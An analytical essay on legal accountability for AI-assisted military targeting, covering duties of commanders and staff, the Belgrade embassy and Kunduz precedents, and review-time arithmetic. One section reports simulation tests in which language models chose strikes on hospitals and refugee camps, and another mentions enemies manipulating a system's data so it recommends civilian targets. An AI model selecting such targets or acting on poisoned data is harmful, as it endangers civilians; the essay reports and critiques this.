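Some officials and lawyers see no problem here. The law of war already places duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and Additional Protocol I separately requires commanders to prevent and report breaches by their subordinates. A court can convict an officer who ignores these duties without relying on an AI principle. The Pentagon takes this position in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The statement places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command", and that chain already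 has a person at every level. A short principle also lasts longer than a list of posts, which will be out of date after the next reorganisation. Naming one officer to check the data could also encourage everybody else to stop checking.

Critics answer that "the chain of command" covers so many people that none of them can know from it what they are supposed to do. In the Warehouse 6 example, it includes both the officer who typed the question and the commander who saw one line on a slide, and the two had very different chances of finding the mistake.

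The Defense Innovation Board justified holding commanders responsible on the grounds that their decisions to use AI would be voluntary, intentional and informed. Jenks points out that other people have already fixed how much risk a system will tolerate by the time a commander receives it. The Board's principles mention development, design, acquisition and testing but do not explain how responsibility for them relates to command. Language models also have settings that other people choose before a commander uses them. In the Warehouse 6 example, an engineer probably chose how many passages the search software would pass on, and the commander may not know about that limit.

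Jenks argues in the Lieber Institute article that testers could face criminal liability if they should have foreseen a dangerous fault and failed to limit it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the fault, nobody would be liable. Jenks notes that the law treats human error in much the same way.

The first view is mostly right about punishment, because existing law can apply to a commander or a planner without a new declaration. It is much weaker on prevention, because the existing duty to verify targets did not keep the Minab school off the target list.

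Making a named post-holder responsible helps only if that person can refuse. They need the authority to stop the work, enough information to know when to stop it, and enough time to do so before missiles are launched. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

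### A one-page assignment for a headquarters

Suppose the headquarters that will later consider Warehouse 6 writes down who is responsible for what before anyone switches the model on. The page might look like this, with the names of an officer and a deputy beside each post.

| Question | Post | Power that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the model's use? | Chief of staff | Approves one version for listed tasks; approval ends when the version changes |
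| Who answers for its data? | Head of intelligence | Sets a maximum age for target records; can block a source |
| Who may forward its drafts? | Trained intelligence officers on a list | Can hold back any draft |
| Who decides? | Commander | Can demand the sources, delay or refuse |
| Who can suspend it? | Operations officer on duty | Can switch it off at once without asking; only the chief of staff can restore it |

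This is already more precise than any of the international texts, yet every line can fail.

The chief of staff might approve the model after watching a demonstration, without access to results showing how often it drops dates when it summarises the headquarters' own files. If the supplier then replaces the model the night before a dawn attack, the approval technically ends, but there is no time for the week of retesting the new model needs. The Cove reports that lawyers are debating whether a change of model should trigger a new legal review. A headquarters could avoid some of these problems by requiring the supplier to keep the approved version available until testers finish with the new one.

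The head of intelligence has an even harder job, because another agency owns the database that holds the nine-year-old record on Warehouse 6. An officer who cannot edit the record can still keep it out of the model's search until someone confirms it, and the age limit would have done this automatically. The limit would not have found the aid agency's message, though, because that required someone who knew that "the old cannery" meant Warehouse 6 and had a free hour to connect the two. If the headquarters makes one major responsible for 40,000 records, the assignment mostly determines who is blamed when something is missed.

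An officer on the forwarding list who can see the model's draft but cannot open the passages behind it has no real basis for holding it back. Even with access to the passages, an officer who must clear forty drafts in an hour has only ninety seconds for each. The Cove suggests a warning tag for recommendations that rest on data of unknown origin or come from a recently updated model. The tag changes the paperwork and triggers a later review, but it deliberately does not stop the strike, so it cannot replace the power to hold back a draft.

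The commander's authority is the most clearly defined on paper, but it is easy to waste. The right to demand sources is of little use if the slide doesn't show that a model wrote the line, or if the analyst who could explain it has gone off shift. If a request arrives while the commander is asleep and the deputy has never trained on the system, the deputy decides with the commander's full authority but very little of the commander's preparation. The Cove proposes a second approving officer for strikes above a set level of risk, along with a maximum delay. This helps only if the second officer sees more than the same slide.

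Whoever has the power to suspend the system, such as the duty officer, has to receive error reports from every shift. Otherwise, an officer who works one shift may see a single odd answer and never learn that two other shifts saw the same thing.

If the headquarters gave up six analysts when the model arrived, switching it off in the middle of an operation could halt planning for days, and a duty officer will hesitate to do that on suspicion alone. According to Liang, the Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon study what AI use does to "essential warfighter skills". Before that study is done, a headquarters can check whether its staff still know how to plan without the model by having them do so one day a month.

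## Forwarding a machine-drafted estimate to the commander

An officer who chooses to forward a model's draft estimate vouches that the sources support its conclusion and that the text shows the commander how far to rely on it. Forwarding an estimate has never meant guaranteeing that it is correct, because careful intelligence work often turns out wrong.

### What each officer vouches for

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out rules for analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts should describe the quality of their sources (including the age of the information), keep reported facts apart from their own judgements, and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. Words of probability have fixed meanings, with "likely" and "probably" both standing for 55 to 80 percent. The reader should also receive the message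 "the analyst intended to send". An analyst who forwards a machine-drafted estimate without studying the evidence has not settled on a message, and so cannot meet that last requirement even if the estimate is right.

The standards do not mention AI, but ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* relies on them to address analytic bias. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that another standard, from December 2024, covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports and generative systems.

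The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) states that users are "not inherently responsible" for what a model produces, but are responsible for any product or decision they make with its help. They should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and label any document that a model wrote even in part. In effect, the draft becomes the officer's own product when they forward it. Because the guidance says "should", an officer who skips the check has not automatically committed an offence, but an investigator would certainly ask why they skipped it.

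A targeting officer vouches that the building at a set of coordinates is a military objective now. Because Article 57 also binds planners, the officer cannot meet the duty to verify by pointing to the commander's approval. It is less clear whether that duty applies to an analyst who summarised port traffic for general use a month earlier. The analyst was probably not planning an attack, even if the summary later ends up in a target folder.

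Legal advisers vouch for how the law applies to the facts they receive. Just Security notes that American forces place a lawyer at each level of the targeting process to confirm that proposed targets are lawful. It is not the lawyers' job to redo the intelligence work, but a lawyer who reads that a building is empty and does not ask how anyone knows is basing a legal opinion on an assumption.

The military lawyers and staff officers whom courts have convicted knowingly took part in crimes. In the High Command trial of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, the German high command's chief lawyer, for his part in drafting criminal orders. In the Hostages trial the same year, another American tribunal acquitted two chiefs of staff, because knowing about crimes did not make them guilty unless they had ordered, abetted or consented to them. An officer who honestly forwards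 a mistaken draft has more reason to worry about disciplinary action, including a charge of dereliction of duty, than about a conviction like Lehmann's.

These duties stay the same when a model writes the draft, but an officer can more easily neglect them without anyone noticing. An officer who writes an estimate by hand has to read at least some of the reports first. When a model writes it, reading the reports is a separate task, and an officer who skips it can forward the same estimate as one who read them.

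### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the main precedent for wrong information passing up the chain of command. An American bomber hit the embassy shortly before midnight on 7 May, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three people and wounding 15 to 20. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms procurement agency.

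The CIA's director told Congress how the mistake happened (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). American intelligence officers began considering the directorate as a target in March. They had its street address, but an air strike needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted three maps, two commercial ones from 1989 and 1996 and a US government one from 1997. None showed the directorate or the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer then estimated the directorate's position with land navigation techniques that soldiers use to locate distant or inaccessible objects. These give only an approximate location, and the building the officer chose was the embassy.

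At the CIA's three meetings on the nomination, nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The location "took on the mantle of fact", in Tenet's words. The package that went to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. They also searched for protected buildings nearby and found none, because the databases still listed the embassy at its old site four miles away.

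Some American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address. Like the analyst's unseen note about the Minab school, this information never reached the people preparing the target. The CIA did not normally assemble target packages by itself, and it had no written procedure for doing so.

One officer nearly stopped the strike. According to *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000), he was on loan to the CIA from another agency and knew Belgrade personally. Targeting was not his job, and he learned of the nomination by chance. On 4 May he phoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and said that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. That evening he found information that supported his claim, but he left for two days of training before passing it on.

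On 7 May he discovered that the directorate was on that night's target list. He reached a different officer in Naples, who told him the aircraft was already on its way. Officers in Europe recalled understanding him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. He never suspected that the building was an embassy. No senior manager who might have been able to intervene heard about his doubts.

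His calls show that a caveat can reach people up the chain without changing their decision. He reported a discrepancy about an address, and the people who heard him did not take it as a reason to stop. A staff officer who doubts a model's draft has to state what the doubt means for the decision, for example that nobody has confirmed the building is the right one and the strike should wait.

The Pentagon accepted the bombing as its own error. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, said senior officers normally assumed a target's location was correct when they approved it, but would have questioned this one if the folder had stated the analyst's method (Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He suggested that folders describe how analysts had located a target, with higher standards for city office buildings than for distinctive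 sites such as oil refineries. Hamre was speaking with hindsight, and the approvers might still have overlooked a line about map techniques. But his proposal applies almost unchanged to a model's summary, which also gives the reader a finding without the method that produced it.

### Who answered for the embassy

In April 2000, the CIA fired one mid-level employee and punished six others, including a senior official and four managers. The penalties ranged from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. They also blocked raises and promotions for a year, according to Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) gives the total as eight people instead of seven. Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts.

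The CIA's spokesman blamed officers "at all levels of responsibility". A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats for a system's failure. In another dispute that reached court, a CIA operative using the pseudonym "Mitford" argued that his boss could have prevented the embassy bombing by consulting people who knew the city (Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*).

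Before settling the penalties, the CIA's accountability board sent follow-up questions to the agency's inspector general, which survive in partly censored form in *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The board asked whether someone had passed on any uncertainty about the location, how the office normally reviewed work, and why an employee had not told a supervisor on the day of the bombing about a conversation suggesting that the building was wrong. An inquiry into a machine-drafted estimate could reuse these questions with few changes. They concern what people told one another, so an officer cannot answer them by showing that someone else made the original mistake.

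The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) did not open a criminal investigation. A committee reviewing the air campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor had recommended against one. The committee found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but it considered that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to try to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

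The committee noted the CIA's punishments but did not assess whether the intelligence officers had been reckless. It did assess this for the aircrew and commanders who bombed a refugee convoy near Djakovica, and decided that their failure to take precautions was not reckless enough for criminal charges.

This is a weak precedent. The committee was advising a prosecutor, not deciding a case, and it relied mostly on public documents. It spoke to nobody who had directed or carried out the bombing, and NATO answered its specific questions only in general terms.

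The reasoning about senior leaders in the Belgrade case would protect a commander less well if the false statement came from a model in the commander's own headquarters. The commander's staff, rather than an outside agency, would have chosen the tool, written the question and forwarded the answer. The case is more worrying for staff officers, because the reported punishments all fell on people in the agency that had prepared and passed on the target package.

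### Four ways to forward a draft

An intelligence officer who has a model's draft and twenty minutes before the briefing can forward the draft unchanged, label it as machine-drafted, verify it or rewrite it.

An officer is most exposed to blame when forwarding a machine-drafted estimate unchanged and unlabeled. The commander can reasonably assume that an officer has read the sources, as is normal for staff estimates, and the officer knows that this is false. If a strike based on the estimate goes wrong, the commander can fairly argue that it was reasonable to rely on the staff. The officer has almost no defense, since saying that the model wrote the estimate only confirms that nobody checked it.

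Labelling the draft corrects the false assumption. The US agency for satellite and map intelligence already marks some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or both. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said commanders needed this to "possibly ask additional questions" (Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*). A label this specific is far more useful than a general warning. The Army's rule requires a label on anything a model wrote "in whole or in part", so a document in which a model only corrected a comma could carry the same label as one in which it invented a target, and commanders would soon stop noticing the label.

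Labeling an estimate as machine-drafted does not excuse the officer from checking it, because the U.S. Army guidance calls for both. The label could even count against the officer by showing that they knew the text needed checking. A commander who has seen the words "machine-drafted, sources not checked" can no longer assume that anyone has read the source reports, and needs some idea of how often the system gets such estimates wrong. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard expected of them. Commanders need this information before the operation, because there is too much of it to fit on a slide.

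Verification protects the officer and the commander best if the officer states exactly what they checked. Opening the cited reports will reveal a missing date or an unsupported claim, but not a report that the search missed, such as the aid agency's message about Warehouse 6. With twenty minutes, the officer might confirm the two or three statements on which civilian lives depend and mark the rest as unchecked. The commander can then assume that the confirmed statements match their sources, though the sources may still be wrong.

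Rewriting the model's summary is the most responsible choice if the officer goes back to the reports. An officer who only rephrases the summary keeps its errors and removes the odd wording that might have made a reader suspicious. The rewritten estimate then reads like the officer's own considered judgement, so the commander will trust it more and the officer will find it harder to disown. The Army's guidance would still call for a label, because a model produced part of the content.

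### Who checked the drafts in two wargames

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two American exercises from July 2025 in which officers worked with Donovan, a system from Scale AI. At the US Army War College, a team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one player still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

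In the other exercise, Army strategists in training drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator pointed out the omission. A real headquarters has no outside facilitator, so it has to assign someone on the staff to look for omissions.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and at the War College Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than current ones. A better model would probably have considered the resource limits. Using one would not settle who is accountable when it misses something else, and "the machine said it was okay" would be no defence under the Army's own guidance. Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to "own" a problem as if its outcome affected them personally. One practical test is whether the officer can defend the estimate to the commander without the model.

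### One missing word

Suppose a report says that the enemy brigade has moved its command post into the basement of a telephone exchange, and that the families on the upper floors "have probably left", according to a source who last visited nine days ago. A model condenses thirty such reports into one page and summarizes this one as "Brigade command post in basement of telephone exchange; upper floors vacated."

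By the American standards, "probably" left a 20 to 45 percent chance that the families were still there. The summary omitted the word, so it no longer conveyed that chance.

A captain asks for the summary, opens three of the thirty reports to check it, and forwards the page without labeling it as machine-drafted. A major reviews it, a targeting officer uses it to estimate civilian deaths at zero, and a lawyer asks how the staff know the building is empty. The major answers truthfully that a human source reported it. The commander approves the strike, which kills eleven people upstairs.

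| Person | What they knew | What they could have found | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | The summary's wording | The full report, which was one click away | Vouched for a report without reading it |
| Major | The wording and a report number, but not that a model wrote the line | The full report | Checked that the reference existed, not that it supported the claim |
| Targeting officer | "Upper floors vacated" | The date of the source's last visit | Entered zero without confirming who was in the building now |
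| Lawyer | That a human source was behind the claim | The source's doubt and the date | Asked the right question but accepted an incomplete answer |
| Commander | One line and an estimate of zero deaths | All of it, by asking | Probably none, unless something on the slide called for a question |

The captain's failure is the clearest, because she was the only one who knew that nobody had read the report. The major's failure is nearly as serious if his job included checking sources, but less serious if the headquarters only expected him to edit. Nobody in the example knew that families were upstairs, and a criminal court cannot combine five people's partial knowledge to prove that one of them had a guilty mind.

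Small changes to the facts would shift the blame considerably. If the captain had noticed "probably" and left it out to save space, she would have known of the risk and hidden it, which is much closer to recklessness. If the software had not let her open the reports, she should have held the draft back or said that she could not check it, and whoever approved the system would share the fault. If she had labelled the page as machine-drafted and unchecked, the major, the targeting officer, the lawyer and the commander would all have been warned, and each would have to explain why they still relied on the word "vacated".

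## Deciding whether to act on the model's advice

The commander who approved the strike on the telephone exchange saw one line of text and an estimate of zero civilian deaths, and both turned out to be wrong. Those errors alone do not make the decision unlawful, because the reasonable commander standard judges a decision on the information available at the time. Courts developed the standard in cases about generals who relied on scouts, maps and human staff. As far as is publicly known, no court has applied it to advice from a language model.

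### Where the standard comes from

The best-known source of the standard is the acquittal of Lothar Rendulic, a German general, on the charge of laying waste to northern Norway. In late 1944 he was leading the 20th Mountain Army out of Finland, which had made a separate peace with the Soviet Union. He said he expected Soviet troops to follow him into the Norwegian province of Finnmark by land or sea. His soldiers drove out the population and destroyed the houses, bridges, roads and ports. The Soviet army halted near the Tana River, in the east of the province, and the larger attack he expected never came.

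The American tribunal in the Hostages trial considered this destruction in 1948. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could support a finding that the destruction was unnecessary, but they judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic knew that the Soviets had ships and usable roads, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges concluded that he may have been mistaken but had committed no crime. They convicted him on other counts, however, and sentenced him to 20 years, as the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948) records.

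The facts of the case now look doubtful. *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Nobuo Hayashi, Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises historical research that found Rendulic did not think the army needed to destroy the whole region. The idea came from the Nazi governor of Norway, Hitler ordered it on 28 October, and Rendulic passed on the order the next day. The prosecutors never asked him why he had not adjusted the destruction to the threat in each area.

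The rule from the case still applies, but it is now stricter. Hayashi writes that a commander's mistake must be both honest and objectively reasonable, and that attackers act unreasonably if they make a mistake because they failed to check the available information. A commander's sincere trust in a model therefore makes the mistake honest, but not necessarily reasonable.

The Nuremberg tribunal was also much harder on Wilhelm List, who had commanded the German forces in south-eastern Europe, and sentenced him to life in prison. Reports sent to his headquarters described the killing of thousands of civilians in reprisal for attacks by others. The judges held that a commanding general cannot plead ignorance of such reports, and must demand more if the ones he receives are plainly inadequate.

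The most quoted wording of the standard comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether someone in the attacker's position, who was reasonably well informed and made "reasonable use of the information available", could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. So the standard allows for darkness, danger and lack of time, but does not excuse a commander who leaves a useful report unread. The judges also held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant.

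The ban on hindsight can also count against a commander. The ICTY's own summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), describes a shelling in which half the victims were soldiers. The judges still found the attack disproportionate because the attackers could clearly expect excessive civilian harm when they planned it.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* puts more weight on good faith. It requires people who plan or authorise attacks to make the necessary judgements in good faith and on the information available at the time. A 2023 revision added that they must presume people and objects to be protected unless that information indicates a military objective. The manual also requires feasible precautions, so sincerity does little to help an officer who skips an easy check, even though good faith sounds easier to show than reasonableness.

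Valentin Jeutner's chapter *Empathy at War* distinguishes whether an act was reasonable from whether a reasonable commander would have done it, two questions that lawyers often merge. Only the second makes judges imagine themselves in the commander's position, which is hard when few officers have held that position. In the abstract of *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff argue that armies must train commanders widely enough for peers to judge one another's decisions. The same problem arises with software that only advises. Until many officers have learned when to distrust a model's summary, a court will have no settled practice to compare a commander's decision with.

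### Colonel Klein and the Kunduz tankers

The closest precedent for a commander who relied on one source comes from Afghanistan. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, and the tankers got stuck on a sandbank in a river about seven kilometres from a German base. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, feared that the fighters would use the tankers as bombs against it.

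An Afghan informant told German intelligence by phone that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. Klein had his staff ask again several times during the night, and the informant gave the same answer. American aircraft sent infrared video of dozens of people around the tankers, but it could not show who they were. The pilots offered to fly low over the site as a warning, and the Germans declined. Klein ordered the strike, and the aircraft dropped two bombs shortly before two in the morning. Many of the people there were villagers who had come to collect fuel. Estimates of the dead go as high as 142, and Germany later made payments for about 90.

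Germany's Federal Prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in April 2010, finding that Klein had believed only insurgents were present and so had not expected civilian deaths. The armed forces dropped their disciplinary inquiry that August. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim by victims' relatives. It held that German state liability law did not cover military operations abroad, and added that Klein had not culpably breached his duties in any case, given what he could know at the time. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found in *Hanan v. Germany* that the German investigation had been adequate, but did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

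These decisions are generous to Klein. The video matched what the informant said about the place and the vehicles, which was a reason to trust him, but it could not confirm the claim on which the villagers' lives depended. Phoning the informant again could only test whether he was consistent. A low pass might have scattered the crowd, and the tankers were not moving. But Klein believed that an attack on his base could come at any time, and the German authorities accepted that he had used the sources available to him.

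In the Warehouse 6 example, the drone detections likewise supported the claim that launch vehicles stood beside the building, but nobody confirmed who was inside. A commander there would have a weaker defence than Klein if the staff could have spent another hour on that question. If an officer asks a model the same question five times, agreement between the answers proves as little as agreement between Klein's phone calls did.

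### What the commander has to know about the system

A model's advice is part of the information available to a commander, and a court would ask how much trust it deserved. Following the advice is not in itself a defence or an offence. Trabucco and Larsen argue that an Israeli commander could not escape blame for civilian deaths by pointing to Gospel, a system that recommends buildings for attack in Gaza. They reason that people at several levels of command authorise each target and remain bound to verify it.

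The commander first needs to know the system's error rate on the task in hand to judge how much to trust its advice. An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because a system can score well on tank parks and badly on warehouses. For targeting, the most important figure is how often the system labels a civilian site as military. For summaries, it is how often the model drops a date or a word such as "probably".

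A confidence score cannot replace these figures. The officer in The Cove has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and sees a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. That number means a 94 percent chance of being right only if testers have found that about 94 of every 100 such recommendations are right. A language model may simply have generated the number as text. The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. This would at least stop a commander from mistaking a model's recommendation for an analyst's, though the commander could still acknowledge the score without knowing what it means.

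The commander also needs to know the date of the oldest fact on which the conclusion depends. Age matters more for some facts than for others, because a warehouse's walls stay in place for decades while families can move in overnight.

Finally, the commander has to know the system's limits, including which files it cannot search and which people its builders overlooked. Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, gives the example of a system that looks for threatening movement. It may flag a disabled person who walks differently or uses a mobility aid, because its training data included no such people. If the output matches what the officers already suspect, they are unlikely to notice the mistake. Trabucco and Larsen add that an enemy could manipulate a system's data so that it recommends civilian areas or friendly troops as targets.

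A commander can do all of this without understanding how the model works inside, just as officers rely on radar without being able to build one. With radar, though, engineers can usually trace a false reading to its cause. Trabucco and Larsen point out that users of many AI systems can neither reconstruct how the system reached a recommendation nor confirm that it worked as intended. Commanders using such systems therefore have to rely mainly on test results, and a commander who has never received any should treat the output as a lead for the staff to follow up, not as a finding.

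A commander's responsibility also depends on what they learn during the operation. In the Lieber Institute article, Jenks extends the example of the two mistaken school strikes by having the commander learn of both errors but send the pilot and the AI-enabled aircraft out again. Further mistakes are then foreseeable. Trabucco and Larsen similarly conclude that a commander has a duty to disregard a system's advice if its output keeps proving wrong, even if a higher headquarters has ordered its use. The commander may therefore have to refuse an order, which is much harder in practice than in legal theory.

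### Drinkall's tests of models' targeting choices

Some evidence about how language models behave is already public. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall tested three models in simulated air wars. Each run had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as railway stations and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each model and gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty figure based on real attacks.

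| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Simulated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | Same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

Every model chose some unlawful targets. Such choices were rare, given that six countries can take up to 252 actions in a run, but the law does not allow even occasional strikes on hospitals. Runs with GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 were clearly less likely to include a civilian strike than runs with LLaMA-3.1, while the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance. The number of civilian strikes did not clearly differ between wars set in the Middle East, Eastern Europe and the South China Sea.

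The tests have weaknesses as evidence about a headquarters. The models played governments rather than advising officers. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. All three models are now well behind the best ones, and none had extra training for military use. Casualties may also have risen in later turns simply because the simulated wars escalated.

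A court could fairly expect the armed forces to run tests like those in Drinkall's study on the model they field and to tell commanders the results, though no court would expect a brigade commander to have read the study. A commander who knew that a model sometimes included protected sites among its options could not reasonably approve a ranked list on the assumption that someone had already removed them. Because models differ, test results for one version are also weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

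### Can a model count as a second source?

Officers like to have two sources for a target. If a model's recommendation is based only on a database, the two together are one source, though a headquarters may mistakenly count them as two. Similarly, a model's summary of twelve reports adds no new evidence, but it may help an officer notice that two of the reports disagree.

A system that examines raw material itself can count as a source, with its own error rate, as long as its builders did not train it to reproduce the labels in the same old database. For example, software that compares last week's satellite image with an older one can find a new fence or a playground that no report mentions.

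To see what a second source adds, suppose a list has 1,000 sites, 900 military and 100 civilian. Before any further check, a site picked at random from the list has a 0.90 chance of being military. The staff then consult an independent source, such as a new drone flight, which indicates "military" for 95 percent of the military sites and, wrongly, for 20 percent of the civilian ones.

| What the staff learn | Military sites | Civilian sites | Chance that the site is military |
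|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Independent source reports "military" | 855 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Independent source reports "civilian" | 45 | 80 | 0.36 |
| A copy of the database reports "military" | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |

The calculation for the second row is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.855 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.98

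The copied source leaves the chance at 0.90 because it reports "military" for every site on the list, including all 100 civilian ones, but on a slide it looks the same as independent confirmation. If the two sources share only some of their data, the chance is between 0.90 and 0.98, and the staff may be unable to tell where in that range it falls.

Even the good check leaves 20 civilian sites among the 875 it supports. No treaty sets a percentage at which a commander may attack, and a 0.98 probability that a building is military does not establish who is inside. The check may be most useful for the 125 sites it reports as civilian, because 80 of them are, and the staff now know which sites to examine more closely.

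The Cove puts the same idea as a question for the legal officer: can the headquarters show, on evidence "independent of the AI", that the target is lawful? This is a good question to ask of every recommendation. For some targets the answer will be no, because the system found them in data that no human has examined. An analyst then has to examine that data before the commander can rely on it.

### When another check is feasible

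The law requires only feasible precautions, so a commander may sometimes attack based on information from a single source. What is feasible depends largely on the kind of target. Trabucco and Larsen distinguish deliberate targets, which are approved in advance, from dynamic ones, which are unexpected or appear too late for the plan. The same legal rules apply to both, but dynamic targets generally leave much less time to decide. A mobile launcher may drive away in five minutes, while an attack on a warehouse can wait until morning unless the enemy is about to move its contents.

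Whether a check is feasible also depends on the danger it creates. If soldiers are under fire from a building, waiting two hours for a drone could get them killed. If the only available check is to send a patrol through a minefield, few lawyers would call it feasible. Phoning an aid agency or looking at a recent satellite image that the headquarters already has is easier to justify as feasible.

The tempo is partly the army's own choice. In the Lieber Institute article, Jenks describes a US Army exercise in which AI and new networks cut the time from detecting a threat to launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That speed could save lives when a missile is incoming, but a strike on a fixed building does not require it, and a commander who acts that quickly anyway cannot use lack of time as an excuse. Systems that propose targets faster create a similar pressure because they do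 not speed up the people who have to verify those targets. Trabucco and Larsen report that Gospel can generate 200 targets in 10 days, where 25 to 30 analysts would need about 200 days.

Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift and must review 1,000 targets between them. They have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes in total, which is an average of 14.4 minutes of one person's attention per target.

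In 14.4 minutes, a reviewer might open the main report, check its date and compare two images, but probably couldn't phone another agency and get a reply. If the rules require two people to review every target, each has 7.2 minutes. If handovers, meals and computer failures take up a quarter of the shift, a single reviewer has 10.8 minutes.

The headquarters could divide the time unevenly, spending ten minutes on each of 850 simple targets and about 39 minutes on each of the other 150. That works only if the staff can tell which targets are simple, and a school that the database lists as part of a naval base looks simple. Sorting the list by the age of the record and the distance to the nearest homes would be safer than sorting it by the model's confidence, because a model given an outdated label may report high confidence.

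The commander can also allow more time or strike fewer targets at first. The same 20 people could give every target a full hour if they had a little over four days, and they may well have that long before a war that their own side plans to start. Alternatively, the commander could strike 250 targets on the first day instead of 1,000. Slowing down carries a military risk, since the enemy can use the delay to disperse or strike first, and the law lets a commander weigh that. But a commander who cites lack of time has to explain why those particular targets could not wait.

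Trabucco and Larsen cite press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individual people as suspected fighters, in which officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They doubt that such a short review preserves the human judgement it is supposed to provide. At that pace, one officer would get through 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. The accounts rest on six unnamed intelligence officers, and The Cove notes that the Israeli military rejected their figures as baseless.

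### When the commander rejects the advice

A commander who departs from a model's advice has to meet the same standard as one who follows it.

Suppose the software in the Warehouse 6 case had found the aid agency's message, and the model had written "possible families inside" beside the target. A commander who read this and struck at once would be in serious legal trouble. In the worked example, an independent report of civilian use cut the chance that a site was military from 0.90 to 0.36. A real warning may lower the chance by less, but the commander would still have to either find out what it was based on before dismissing it or call off the strike.

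The law is less clear if the warning reached the headquarters but not the commander. The Nuremberg ruling against List suggests that a general must answer for reports sent to his staff. Hubert Lanz, another defendant in that trial, said he had been too busy as a tactical commander to attend to reprisals, and the judges called this "a very lame excuse". But both men had ignored the killing of civilians by their own side over many months. A court might well refuse to extend those rulings to a single alert that a duty officer had to open three menus to see.

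If a system marks 400 of 1,000 targets as possibly civilian and most of these warnings are false, officers will start dismissing them without checking. A commander can reasonably dismiss a warning when someone has found its cause, for example a school that closed and became a barracks last year. Dismissing one because the last fifty were false is much riskier, since the commander then has no information about this building. A headquarters that does this should have the system repaired or stop using it.

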